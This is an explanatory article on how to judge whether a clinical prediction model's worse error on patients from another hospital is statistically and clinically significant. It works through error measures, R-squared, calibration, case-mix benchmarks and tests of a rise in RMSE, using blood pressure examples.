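# Clinical and statistical significance when a medical prediction model performs worse on new patients

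## External validation, prediction error and two meanings of significance

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, to estimate something not yet known. The estimate may be a probability, such as the risk of dying within 30 days, or a quantity, such as blood pressure. Researchers build the model on patients whose outcomes are already on record and then test it on other patients. The errors usually grow when those other patients come from a different hospital, and someone has to judge whether the increase matters.

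Azam and Singh (2025), in one version of *When Validation Fails*, reported such a case from intensive care. Their model predicted systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 6.03 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) on patients from the hospital that supplied the development data. On patients from a second group of hospitals, the error was 7.84 mmHg, a rise of 1.81. They reported a p-value below 0.001 for the drop in performance, which makes the rise look serious, but they also compared the rise with a clinical threshold of 5 mmHg, which makes it look small.

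### Internal and external validation

External validation means testing a model on patients from a different source than the one it was built on, while internal validation uses held-out patients from the same source. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, also count later patients from the same hospital as external, but a new hospital is the more common meaning and the one that applies to the blood pressure case. Researchers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting it, and measure how far its predictions are from the actual outcomes, as Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*.

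Even in internal validation, a model usually performs worse than on the data used to build it. A model with many adjustable parts will fit chance patterns in its own data, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly built a model of death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise, using samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. They measured performance with the c statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who did not (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). A model built on all the patients had a c statistic of 0.815. Models built and tested on the same small samples had values from 0.7 to just under 1, which were too high on average. Cross-validation,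 which leaves out one portion of the data at a time and tests the model on it, removes most of this overestimate but doesn't show how the model would perform at another hospital.

A model may perform differently at another hospital partly because the patients differ. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, a change in case mix, meaning the make-up of the group and how widely its outcomes and predictors vary, can alter performance even when every predictor has the same effect as before. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external validation of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median c statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the latter to 0.68, so about a third of the loss arose because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to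 tell apart, not because the models had become worse.

Measurement differs between sites too. Blood pressure readings depend on the method and timing, and a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's equipment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a program for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that scored 0.78 on its test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on factors such as scanner model and order priority, the score fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. More careful measurement at the new site does not necessarily improve the model's performance, because the model was trained on less careful measurements.

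A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. In a British and Irish series running from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, only 84 of which included an external validation. On average, the c statistic (which they call AUROC) was 0.037 lower at new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, and they suspect that the rises reflect differences in case mix. A review of kidney injury models, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found that losses of nearly 0.05 to 0.1 were common. These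 figures are for models that predict events. There is less evidence here on models that predict quantities, but at least one performed consistently. *OmniTFT* (2025) reports that its model, which forecasts blood pressure and other vital signs in intensive care, had errors of about the same size in all three datasets.

A hospital's average prediction error also hides differences between patients. In data from five centres that replace heart valves through a catheter, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that prediction error grew as patients became less like those in the development data. At one hospital, the error rose gradually and then jumped in the most dissimilar tenth of patients. The loss of performance from internal to external validation (degradation) may therefore be mild for most patients and severe for a few.

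### Five measures of error

For a quantity such as blood pressure, the error for one patient is the prediction minus the true value. There are several ways to boil a list of errors down to one number, and they can disagree about whether a model is good. Here are five invented systolic readings, in mmHg:

| Patient | True value | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 119 | +9 | 81 |
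| B | 120 | 121 | +1 | 1 |
| C | 130 | 133 | +3 | 9 |
| D | 140 | 145 | +5 | 25 |
| E | 150 | 147 | −3 | 9 |

**Mean error**, or bias, is the average of the errors. The errors here add up to 15 mmHg, so the mean error is 3 mmHg and the model's predictions are too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, as patient E's −3 and patient C's +3 do, so a model can have a mean error of zero and still make a large error on every patient.

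**SD of error** is the standard deviation of the individual errors, which measures how much they scatter around the mean error. Subtracting the mean error of 3 mmHg from each error leaves 6, −2, 0, 2 and −6. The squares of these differences add up to 80. Dividing by five gives 16, and the square root is 4 mmHg.

**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Here the absolute errors add up to 9 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 21, so the MAE is 21 / 5 = 4.2 mmHg.

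**Root mean squared error (RMSE)** is the square root of the average squared error. Here the squared errors add up to 125 and average 25, so the RMSE is 5 mmHg. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so Patient A accounts for 65% of the total squared error but 43% of the total absolute error.

**R-squared** compares the average squared error with the variance of the true values, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Here the average squared error is 25 and the variance is 200, so R-squared is 1 − 25/200, or 0.875. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of zero means that the model does no better than predicting the test patients' average, 130, for everyone. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* makes the same point using RMSE, noting that a model is no better than the average when its RMSE equals the standard deviation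 of the outcome, which is 14.1 mmHg in this example. On new patients, R-squared can also be negative, which means that the model does worse than predicting their average.

Three of these numbers fit together exactly:

RMSE² = (mean error)² + (SD of error)²

In the example, 25 = 9 + 16. Each error is the mean error plus that patient's deviation from it. Squaring this sum and averaging over patients gives the squared mean error plus the average squared deviation, because the cross term is a multiple of the average deviation, which is zero by construction. The identity holds only if every average divides by the number of patients, n. Many statistics programs divide by n − 1 when they compute a standard deviation, which here would give 4.47 instead of 4 and a total of 29 instead of 25. With a thousand patients the difference is negligible.

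RMSE therefore equals the SD of error when the mean error is zero, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out. An RMSE alone doesn't show what kind of mistake the model makes. Subtracting 3 mmHg from every prediction in the table would cut the RMSE from 5 to 4, but subtracting a constant doesn't change the scatter. An appendix to *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves a version of the identity that splits the scatter into two parts. One part arises when the predictions and the true values differ in spread, and the other when they do not rise and fall together. For the five patients, these parts are about 6.2 and 9.8, which add up to the 16 above.

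Researchers have not agreed on a single standard measure. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, argue for R-squared. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends reporting several measures together, including R-squared, the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome (the mean error), and the variance of the individual differences. Reporting several measures seems safer when comparing hospitals, because the mean error and the scatter can change by different amounts.

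### Statistical significance

A model will almost never have exactly the same RMSE in two groups of patients, even if it works equally well in both populations, because each group is only a sample. For degradation, the null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, meaning that the RMSE would be the same at both sites if researchers could test the model on unlimited patients from each.

The p-value measures how well the data fit that supposition. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it using a test statistic, which measures the distance between the data and what the assumptions predict. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption were correct, including the null hypothesis. So a p-value of 0.001 means that a gap this large or larger would occur about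 once in a thousand repetitions if there were no real difference and nothing else had gone wrong. Greenland and colleagues stress the second condition, since a small p-value can also come from a breach of the study protocol, or from researchers running many analyses and publishing the one with the smallest p-value.

A result is statistically significant when its p-value is at or below a cut-off that the researchers fixed in advance, usually 0.05. Statistical significance does not measure the size of the difference or give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. People with training often get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and statistics teachers. It found misinterpretations in every group,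 and a common one was mistaking statistical significance for clinical relevance.

A 95% confidence interval gives more information than a p-value for zero difference. Researchers can test any value for the true rise, such as 1 or 5 mmHg, and the interval contains the values that would give p-values above 0.05. Suppose an observed rise of 1.8 mmHg had an interval from 1.2 to 2.4 (invented figures again). A true rise of 1.5 or 2 would fit the data well, but zero or 5 would fit poorly. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way over many studies will contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

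### Clinical significance, acceptance limits and margins

Clinical significance has no universally agreed definition, as *Use of Research in the Nursing Practice* notes. Psychotherapy researchers sometimes use the term only for a change that moves a patient out of the range of a disorder. More broadly, it means that a difference is large enough to matter for patients or their care, a meaning that suits prediction models better. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* contrasts this with statistical significance by comparing blood pressure reductions of 1 mmHg and 10 mmHg. Both become statistically significant once the sample is large enough, but the paper treats only the 10 mmHg reduction as clinically meaningful.

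The same size of prediction error can matter for one patient and make no difference for another. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found that it overestimated risk by 5 to 30 percentage points in patients with a predicted risk above 30%. They thought this was unlikely to change treatment, since doctors would consider those patients high-risk anyway. The predictions were very good between 5% and 10%, where the estimate is more likely to affect a treatment decision.

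To judge clinical significance by a number, someone has to choose a clinical threshold, the value beyond which error is considered to matter for care. Collins and colleagues admit that deciding what level of performance is inadequate is subjective. The threshold can apply to the level of error or to the change in error between settings. An **acceptance limit** is the largest error a model or device may have and still be used. A **margin** is the largest increase in error that people will tolerate from one setting to another.

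The best-known acceptance limit for blood pressure is the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) criterion, which requires a mean error of at most 5 mmHg and an SD of error of at most 8 mmHg. It is a rule for measuring devices, but model developers also use it. *Continuous Monitoring of Blood Pressure with Evidential Regression* (2021), for example, reports that its model passed for systolic pressure with a mean error of 0.337 and an SD of 7.058, and adds the condition that the test include at least 85 people. The criterion does not require testing at a second hospital or comparison with earlier results for the same model.

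A model can meet a limit on its error but exceed the margin for how much that error may increase, or the reverse. For example, a hospital might use the 8 mmHg limit on SD of error and also set a margin of 2 mmHg for any increase in it. If a model's SD rises from 7.5 to 8.5 mmHg, the increase is within the margin, but the SD is now over the limit. A rise from 3 to 6 mmHg exceeds the margin, although the SD is still well under the limit. Azam and Singh used 5 mmHg as a margin when they compared it with a rise in RMSE.

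## How RMSE and R-squared change when the patients change

RMSE depends only on the errors, but R-squared also depends on how widely the outcome varies among the test patients. If the spread of blood pressure differs between the old and new hospitals, the two measures can change by different amounts or even in opposite directions.

### The equation linking RMSE, R-squared and outcome SD

With the variance written as the square of the outcome's standard deviation (SD), the definition of R-squared becomes:

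R² = 1 − RMSE² / SD²

Rearranging this gives RMSE² = SD² × (1 − R²), and taking square roots gives two more forms:

RMSE = SD × √(1 − R²)

SD = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

The last form is handy when a paper reports RMSE and R-squared but leaves out the spread of the outcome. An RMSE of 9 mmHg with an R-squared of 0.64 implies an outcome SD of 9 / 0.6, or 15 mmHg. Doing this for both hospitals shows whether the spread changed between them. Here are some invented results for one model:

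| Test patients | Outcome SD (mmHg) | RMSE (mmHg) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 15 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Hospital C | 20 | 12 | 0.64 |
| Hospital D | 10 | 8 | 0.36 |

At hospital B the errors are the same size as before, but R-squared is higher because the patients vary more. At hospital C the RMSE is a third larger and R-squared is unchanged. Hospital D has by far the lowest R-squared but also the smallest errors, so a doctor there can expect a patient's prediction to be closer to the truth than at the other hospitals.

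The teaching note *Computing R2/The evils of R2* works through similar cases for a model with one predictor. The variance that the predictor explains is its squared coefficient times its own variance. With a coefficient of 3, a predictor variance of 4 and a leftover variance of 27, R-squared is 36 / (36 + 27), or 0.57. Cutting the leftover variance to 9 raises R-squared to 0.80, and the typical error falls from 5.2 to 3. Tripling the predictor's variance instead also raises R-squared to 108 / (108 + 27), or 0.80, but the typical error stays at 5.2. R-squared alone can't distinguish the two changes. Correlation has the same weakness because it is higher when the true values cover a wide range, as *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* points out.

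### How far RMSE can rise when a model fails

Suppose that the outcome SD is the same at both hospitals and that the model loses all its predictive value at the new one, so that it does no better than predicting the average there. Its R-squared is then zero and its RMSE equals the outcome SD. It started with an RMSE of SD × √(1 − R²), so the rise is:

largest rise in RMSE = SD × (1 − √(1 − R²))

where R² is the value at the original hospital. For an outcome SD of 17 mmHg, this gives:

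| R-squared at the original hospital | RMSE there (mmHg) | Rise if the model fails completely (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 7.6 | 9.4 |

A weak model can become useless with only a small rise in RMSE. If its R-squared was 0.20, the rise would be less than 2 mmHg, and someone who had set a margin of 5 mmHg would conclude that the degradation was tolerable.

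For a margin of m to detect a complete failure, the largest rise has to be at least m. That requires √(1 − R²) to be no more than 1 − m/SD, and squaring both sides gives:

R² ≥ 1 − (1 − m/SD)²

With an outcome SD of 17 mmHg and a margin of 5 mmHg, the initial R-squared must be at least 1 − (12/17)², or about 0.50. This means the model's original RMSE must be at least 5 mmHg below the SD, because otherwise a rise of 5 mmHg would take it above the SD. The requirement is stricter when patients' outcomes vary less. With an SD of 10 mmHg, the same margin requires an initial R-squared of at least 0.75. With an SD of 17 mmHg and a margin of 2 mmHg, the minimum is only 0.22.

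The RMSE can rise by more than this if the outcome SD also rises, or if the model does worse than predicting the average. A rise above 5 mmHg is therefore possible for a weak model, but a margin that can be exceeded only in one of those cases is a poor safeguard. This calculation is worth doing before choosing a margin.

### Negative R-squared and percentage drops

A model can have a negative R-squared even when it ranks patients well. Suppose the outcome SD at a new hospital is 10 mmHg, the SD of the errors is 6 mmHg, and predictions are on average 9 mmHg too high. The mean squared error is 81 + 36 = 117 and the outcome variance is 100, so R-squared is −0.17. Subtracting 9 mmHg from every prediction would raise R-squared to 0.64 without changing how patients are ranked.

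Some authors use a different formula for R-squared. Archer, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, divide the variance of the errors, not the mean squared error, by the outcome variance. A constant bias doesn't affect that version, which would be 0.64 in this example before any correction. Others report the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. This equals R-squared for an ordinary regression on its own data, but *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) shows that the two differ on held-out patients. The choice of formula also matters when calculating the outcome SD from RMSE and R-squared. Combining the RMSE in this example (10.8 mmHg) with 0.64 would give an SD of 18 mmHg instead of 10.

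Overfitting can also make R-squared negative, even when the hospital stays the same. Tipton calculates how much of the outcome variance the predictors must truly explain before a regression can be expected to beat the average outcome at predicting patients left out one at a time. With 100 patients and ten evenly spread predictors, the threshold is about 12%. It rises to about 19% when the predictors are skewed and correlated, because a few unusual patients have a large influence on the fit.

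Researchers often describe degradation as a percentage drop in R-squared, which is hard to interpret. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is a 25% drop and a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 is a 75% drop, but both are losses of 15 percentage points of outcome variance. If the outcome SD stays at 17 mmHg, the RMSE rises by 1.9 mmHg in the first case and 1.4 mmHg in the second, so the 75% drop corresponds to the smaller increase in error. The percentage drop exceeds 100% if R-squared falls below zero.

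A small percentage drop in R-squared can also be misleading. Archer and colleagues describe a model of children's fat-free mass (on a logarithmic scale) with an R-squared of 0.95 in the development data, which covered ages 4 to 15, and 0.90 in a validation on 176 children aged 11 to 12. R-squared fell by about 5%, but the unexplained share of the variance doubled. If the outcome SD had been the same in both groups, the RMSE would have risen by 41%. But the second group covered a much narrower range of ages, so its outcomes probably varied less, and if their variance was half as large, the RMSE stayed the same.

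R-squared is also imprecise in small samples. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* describes a model of back pain intensity that had an R-squared of 0.40 when tested on 53 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 would take 886 people.

### Three causes of a drop

Performance can drop because the case mix is different, because relationships in the model are wrong for the new patients, or because the hospital has changed how it measures the true value. These causes call for different responses, and more than one may be present.

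A narrower case mix lowers R-squared, as at hospital D. Case mix can also change RMSE, because some patients are harder to predict than others. For example, if a model has an RMSE of 6 mmHg in stable patients and 12 mmHg in patients in shock, its overall RMSE is 7.6 mmHg at a hospital where 20% of patients are in shock and 9.5 mmHg at a hospital where 50% are. The model is equally accurate at both hospitals for each kind of patient.

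Wrong relationships between the predictors and the outcome are a fault in the model, at least for the new hospital. The model may have overfitted its development data, or a predictor may have a different effect at the new site, for example because doctors there give a drug to different patients. But fitted coefficients also vary by chance. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) fitted the same model of deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg) to four datasets. The coefficient for cancer was 0.50 in the development data and −0.07 in one of the others, but the standard errors were 0.26 and 0.43, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

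The reference value, which researchers treat as the truth, may be noisier at the new hospital. If its random error is unrelated to the model's error, their squares add. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 8 mmHg when compared with patients' actual blood pressure. Compared with readings from a cuff that has a random error of 6 mmHg, its RMSE would be √(64 + 36), or 10 mmHg. The model would seem to have become 2 mmHg worse, although only the reference had changed. A cuff that reads consistently low would add a mean error that could be mistaken for the model's.

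Debray and colleagues propose measuring how different the patients are before interpreting a change in performance. One of their methods is to build a second model that predicts which dataset each patient came from. If its predictions are poor, the case mix is similar, and the validation mostly tests whether the original result can be reproduced. For the thrombosis model, this second model had a c statistic of 0.56 for one validation dataset, which is close to guessing, and 0.71 and 0.68 for the other two. The thrombosis model itself had a c statistic of 0.79 in the development data. It fell to 0.76 in the dataset with the most similar patients and rose to 0.82 and 0.85 in the other two, where predicted risks varied more widely. A lower c statistic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the new patients are less similar to the original ones.

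### Calibration and what recalibration can repair

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and true values. For a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, researchers check it by fitting a straight line to the new patients:

true value = intercept + slope × prediction + residual

Perfect calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is a common result of overfitting. If the slope is 0.8, patients whose predictions are 20 mmHg above the mean prediction have true values that average only 16 mmHg above the mean true value.

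The intercept is hard to interpret on its own because it refers to a patient with a predicted blood pressure of zero. Researchers therefore usually report calibration-in-the-large, which is the average true value minus the average prediction. This is the mean error with its sign reversed, and equals the intercept when the slope is fixed at 1.

Checking only the average prediction or only the calibration slope is not enough. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack whose average predicted risk was almost exactly right (the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01), but its calibration slope was 0.72. They also recommend plotting a smooth curve of true against predicted values, because a straight line may not show errors in one part of the range.

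Recalibration replaces each prediction with the value on the fitted line. The line also shows how much error this can remove, because the residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with the predictions:

RMSE² = (mean error)² + (1 − slope)² × (variance of predictions) + (variance of residuals)

Suppose a model had an RMSE of 10 mmHg at its original hospital. At a new hospital, its predictions are on average 5 mmHg too high and have an SD of 20 mmHg, the calibration slope is 0.8, and the residuals around the calibration line have a variance of 128. The squared RMSE is 25 + 16 + 128 = 169, so the RMSE is 13. Correcting the average error reduces it to 12, and correcting the slope too reduces it to 11.3. Recalibration has therefore removed 1.7 of the 3 mmHg rise. The rest could come from patients who are harder to predict, noisier reference measurements, or wrong weights on individual predictors.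 Debray and colleagues say that if the weights are the problem, researchers may have to re-estimate them or add predictors.

A straight-line correction with a positive slope also keeps the patients in the same order. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, the Framingham model, which predicts who will develop high blood pressure, overestimated the risk. A simple recalibration fixed this without changing how well the model separated high-risk from low-risk people.

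Recalibration needs local patients with known outcomes. Archer and colleagues give figures for a systolic blood pressure model with an R-squared of 0.5 and an outcome SD of 20 mmHg. About 31 patients are enough to estimate the mean error to within 5 mmHg, but estimating the calibration slope to within 0.1 takes 386. A hospital with a few dozen patients can correct a large bias but shouldn't put much trust in a corrected slope.

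A model's overall error can stay about the same on new patients even when the model needs recalibrating. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* took a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy and tested it on 100 patients from another source. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a predicted probability, improved slightly, from 0.215 in the development data to 0.207 in the new patients. The c statistic also held up, but the model substantially overestimated the risk. A quarter of the new patients developed the condition, so predicting 25% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The model's score was worse than that, which is equivalent to a negative R-squared. Its calibration slope was close to 1, so most of the problem was that its predictions were too high on average, which is the easiest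 kind of miscalibration to correct.

### Benchmark values

A model's performance at the original hospital may be the wrong standard for a new one. In *External validity of risk models*, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed comparing the observed performance with benchmarks that allow for the new case mix. One benchmark is the performance expected if the model were correct at the new site. For a model that predicts whether an event will occur, researchers calculate this by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the new patients' predicted risks and measuring how well the model predicts the simulated outcomes. Another benchmark is the performance after refitting the model to the new patients' real outcomes.

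Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tried this on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one simulation the new patients were more alike but the predictor had the same effect. The c statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The benchmark for a correct model was also 0.88 to 0.89, so the fall was due to case mix. In another, the new patients varied more and the predictor had a weaker effect. The c statistic stayed at 0.92, which looks like a success, but a correct model would have reached 0.96. The wider case mix had hidden a real fault. (A permutation test for transportability gave misleading results in both simulations.)

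The same patterns appeared in real data on traumatic brain injury. A model predicting death within six months had a c statistic of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of these it was 0.68 against a benchmark of 0.69, so the model did about as well as it could in those patients. In another it was 0.72, slightly better than in the original trial, but the benchmark was 0.77 and refitting the model gave 0.79.

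This work concerns models of events, but the reasoning also applies to models of blood pressure. If a model is correct at the new hospital and its errors have the same spread for every kind of patient, its expected RMSE is the same as before. Its expected R-squared is the variance of its predictions divided by the sum of that variance and the squared RMSE. For example, if the RMSE is 10 mmHg and the predictions at the original hospital have an SD of 15 mmHg, R-squared there is 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. If the predictions at the new hospital have an SD of only 10 mmHg, a correct model would have an R-squared of 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.50. An observed R-squared of 0.30 would then be a reason to think the model is wrong for the new patients, but a value near 0.50 would not.

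Refitting the model on the new patients helps to explain a rise in RMSE. If the expected RMSE is 10 mmHg, the original model's is 13 and the refitted model's is 12, then about 1 mmHg of the rise comes from relationships between the predictors and blood pressure that are wrong for the new patients. The other 2 mmHg come from blood pressure that is harder to predict with these predictors, or from a noisier reference. Repeated reference measurements on the same patients would help to tell these apart. If errors are larger in patients in shock, the expected RMSE has to account for how many such patients the new hospital has. The refitted model can also overfit, which makes the original look worse by comparison.

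### Matching the new patients to the old ones

Another way to allow for case mix is to weight the new patients so that, as a group, they resemble the development patients. A kind of patient that is twice as common in the development data as at the new hospital counts double. If the model's performance recovers after weighting, case mix probably explains the drop.

In 2026, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* proposed a version of this that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress patients' data and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs data less accurately for patients unlike those it was trained on, so the reconstruction error shows how unusual a patient is. Earlier methods had to train a new model on both sets of patients for every comparison, but the developers of a prediction model can train an autoencoder once and share it without sharing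 patient records.

The researchers tested the approach on 10,693 heart valve patients from five Dutch hospitals. They built a model to predict death within 30 days using data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test hospital once. In ordinary external validation, the Brier score differed from the internal result at four of the five hospitals. After matching, the difference shrank or disappeared at three of these (hospitals 1, 3 and 4) but remained at hospital 5.

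They explain the result at hospital 5 by saying that similar patients had different outcomes there. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, and weighting only raised it to 2.8%. Weighting uses only the predictors, so it can't correct a difference in how they relate to the outcome. The Brier score also depends on how common deaths are. Predicting the average death rate for everyone would give a score of about 0.026 at a death rate of 2.7% and 0.033 at 3.4%, so the hospitals' scores would differ somewhat even if the model were equally good at both. Comparing each score with its own baseline of this kind would have made the result easier to interpret.

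Matching also fails when the new hospital has few or no patients of a kind that was common in the development data, because weighting can't make up for missing patients. Even when it works, matching measures performance on the original population, while a hospital considering the model needs to know how it performs on its own patients. At hospitals 1, 4 and 5, the dissimilar patients, for whom the model's predictions were worse, were a substantial share of the total.

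## What a p-value says about a drop in performance

The usual test of degradation has a null hypothesis of no difference at all. This is almost certainly false, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals, so the true RMSEs will differ too, even if only by 0.05 mmHg. The test therefore mostly shows whether the sample was large enough to detect the difference.

A hospital considering the model wants to know how much larger the errors are, what caused the increase, and whether it is more than doctors can tolerate. The last question calls for a test against a margin instead of zero. The p-value only measures how easily chance differences in which patients ended up in each sample could have produced an increase this large.

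### The standard error of an RMSE

To test a rise in RMSE, researchers need to know how much an RMSE varies from one sample of patients to the next. The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation that an estimate would have over many repeated samples. For n independent errors that follow a normal distribution around zero, it is approximately:

SE(RMSE) ≈ RMSE / √(2n)

Martin Bland derives the equivalent formula for a standard deviation in the University of York's *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?* The sum of n squared normal errors, divided by their true variance σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The square root of a chi-squared variable has a variance of about 1/2. The RMSE is that square root multiplied by σ/√n, so its variance is about σ²/(2n) and its standard error is about σ/√(2n). Ahn and Fessler (2003) use n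 − 1 instead of n in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, because a standard deviation uses one degree of freedom to estimate the mean.

The standard error, as a percentage of the RMSE, depends only on the number of patients. It is about 9% with 60 patients, 5% with 200 and 1% with 5,000.

Bland points out that the formula needs normal errors however large the sample is. Faber (1999), in *Estimating the uncertainty in estimates of root mean square error of prediction*, found in a small simulation that the chi-squared approximation worked for prediction errors once he had removed extreme outliers. Clinical data often have such outliers, which may come from the patients who matter most. In the earlier example, 20% of a hospital's patients are in shock, with an RMSE of 12 mmHg, and the rest are stable, with an RMSE of 6 mmHg. Even if the errors are normal within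 each group, the combined errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true standard error of the overall RMSE is 36% larger than the formula gives.

An interval based on the observed spread of the squared errors avoids this problem. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) calculates the mean of the squared errors, m, and its standard error, s, then takes the square roots of m − 2s and m + 2s as the limits for the RMSE. For example, if m is 144 and s is 26, the RMSE is 12 mmHg and the interval runs from 9.6 to 14.0. The method still needs enough patients for the mean squared error to be roughly normally distributed across samples, and a few very large errors can raise the number needed.

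### A tiny rise and a large one

Suppose a model has an RMSE of 10.0 mmHg at its original hospital and 10.2 at a new one, with 50,000 independent readings from each. The standard errors are 10.0/√(2 × 50,000) = 0.0316 and 10.2/√(2 × 50,000) = 0.0323. Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0316² + 0.0323²), or 0.045 mmHg. The rise of 0.2 mmHg in typical error is too small for anyone treating a patient to notice, but it is 4.4 times its standard error (z = 4.4), which gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

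Now suppose the RMSE rises from 10 to 12 mmHg, with 60 patients at each hospital. The standard errors are 0.91 and 1.10 mmHg, which combine to 1.43 mmHg. The rise is ten times as large as before, but z is 1.4 and p is 0.16, so it is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.8 to 4.8 mmHg.

The table adds two smaller samples with the rise of 0.2 mmHg:

| RMSE, original and new (mmHg) | Independent readings per hospital | z | p-value | 95% interval for the rise (mmHg) |
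|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 10.2 | 500 | 0.4 | 0.66 | −0.7 to 1.1 |
| 10.0 and 10.2 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.16 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 10.0 and 10.2 | 50,000 | 4.4 | 0.00001 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 10.0 and 12.0 | 60 | 1.4 | 0.16 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

A rise of 0.2 mmHg in 5,000 patients and a rise of 2 mmHg in 60 have the same p-value but very different intervals. With 5,000 patients, a rise of 1 mmHg is implausible, while with 60 the data fit anything from a slight improvement to a rise of nearly 5 mmHg.

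Researchers sometimes judge a change by whether the separate intervals for the two RMSEs overlap, which is too strict. With 130 patients at each hospital, RMSEs of 10 and 12 mmHg would have intervals of 8.8 to 11.2 and 10.5 to 13.5. These overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.04.

### Tests for a change in error

The University of Toronto's *Comparison of standard deviations* describes the F-test, which compares the variances of two samples. In the 60-patient example, the ratio of the squared RMSEs is 144/100 = 1.44. If the true RMSEs were equal and the errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero, the ratio would be at least this far from 1, in either direction, about 16% of the time. This result agrees with the z-test above, and outliers distort both tests in the same way.

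Researchers can also apply the F-test to the SDs of error, but this ignores any change in the mean error. Wetzel (2024), in *An Examination of Comparing Two Chemometric Methods*, summarises a tutorial by the statistician Tom Fearn, who recommends testing bias and variance separately. Separate tests can detect a problem that a test of RMSE misses. Suppose the SD of error is 10 mmHg at both hospitals, but the mean error goes from 0 to 5 mmHg. The RMSE rises from 10 to 11.2, and with 60 patients at each hospital the p-value for that rise is about 0.4. The difference of 5 mmHg in mean error has a standard error of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the model has a new bias.

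The bootstrap estimates sampling variation by drawing new samples from the data, and does not assume normal errors. For 60 patients at each hospital, it works as follows:

1. Draw 60 patients at random from the original hospital's sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Do the same at the new hospital.
3. Calculate the RMSE in each new sample and subtract one from the other.
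4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the change is statistically significant at the 5% level. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) uses this approach to compare two weather models, with a ratio of RMSEs instead of a difference. The bootstrap can't make up for a small sample, though. If none of the 60 patients was in shock, resampling them can't show how the model performs on patients in shock.

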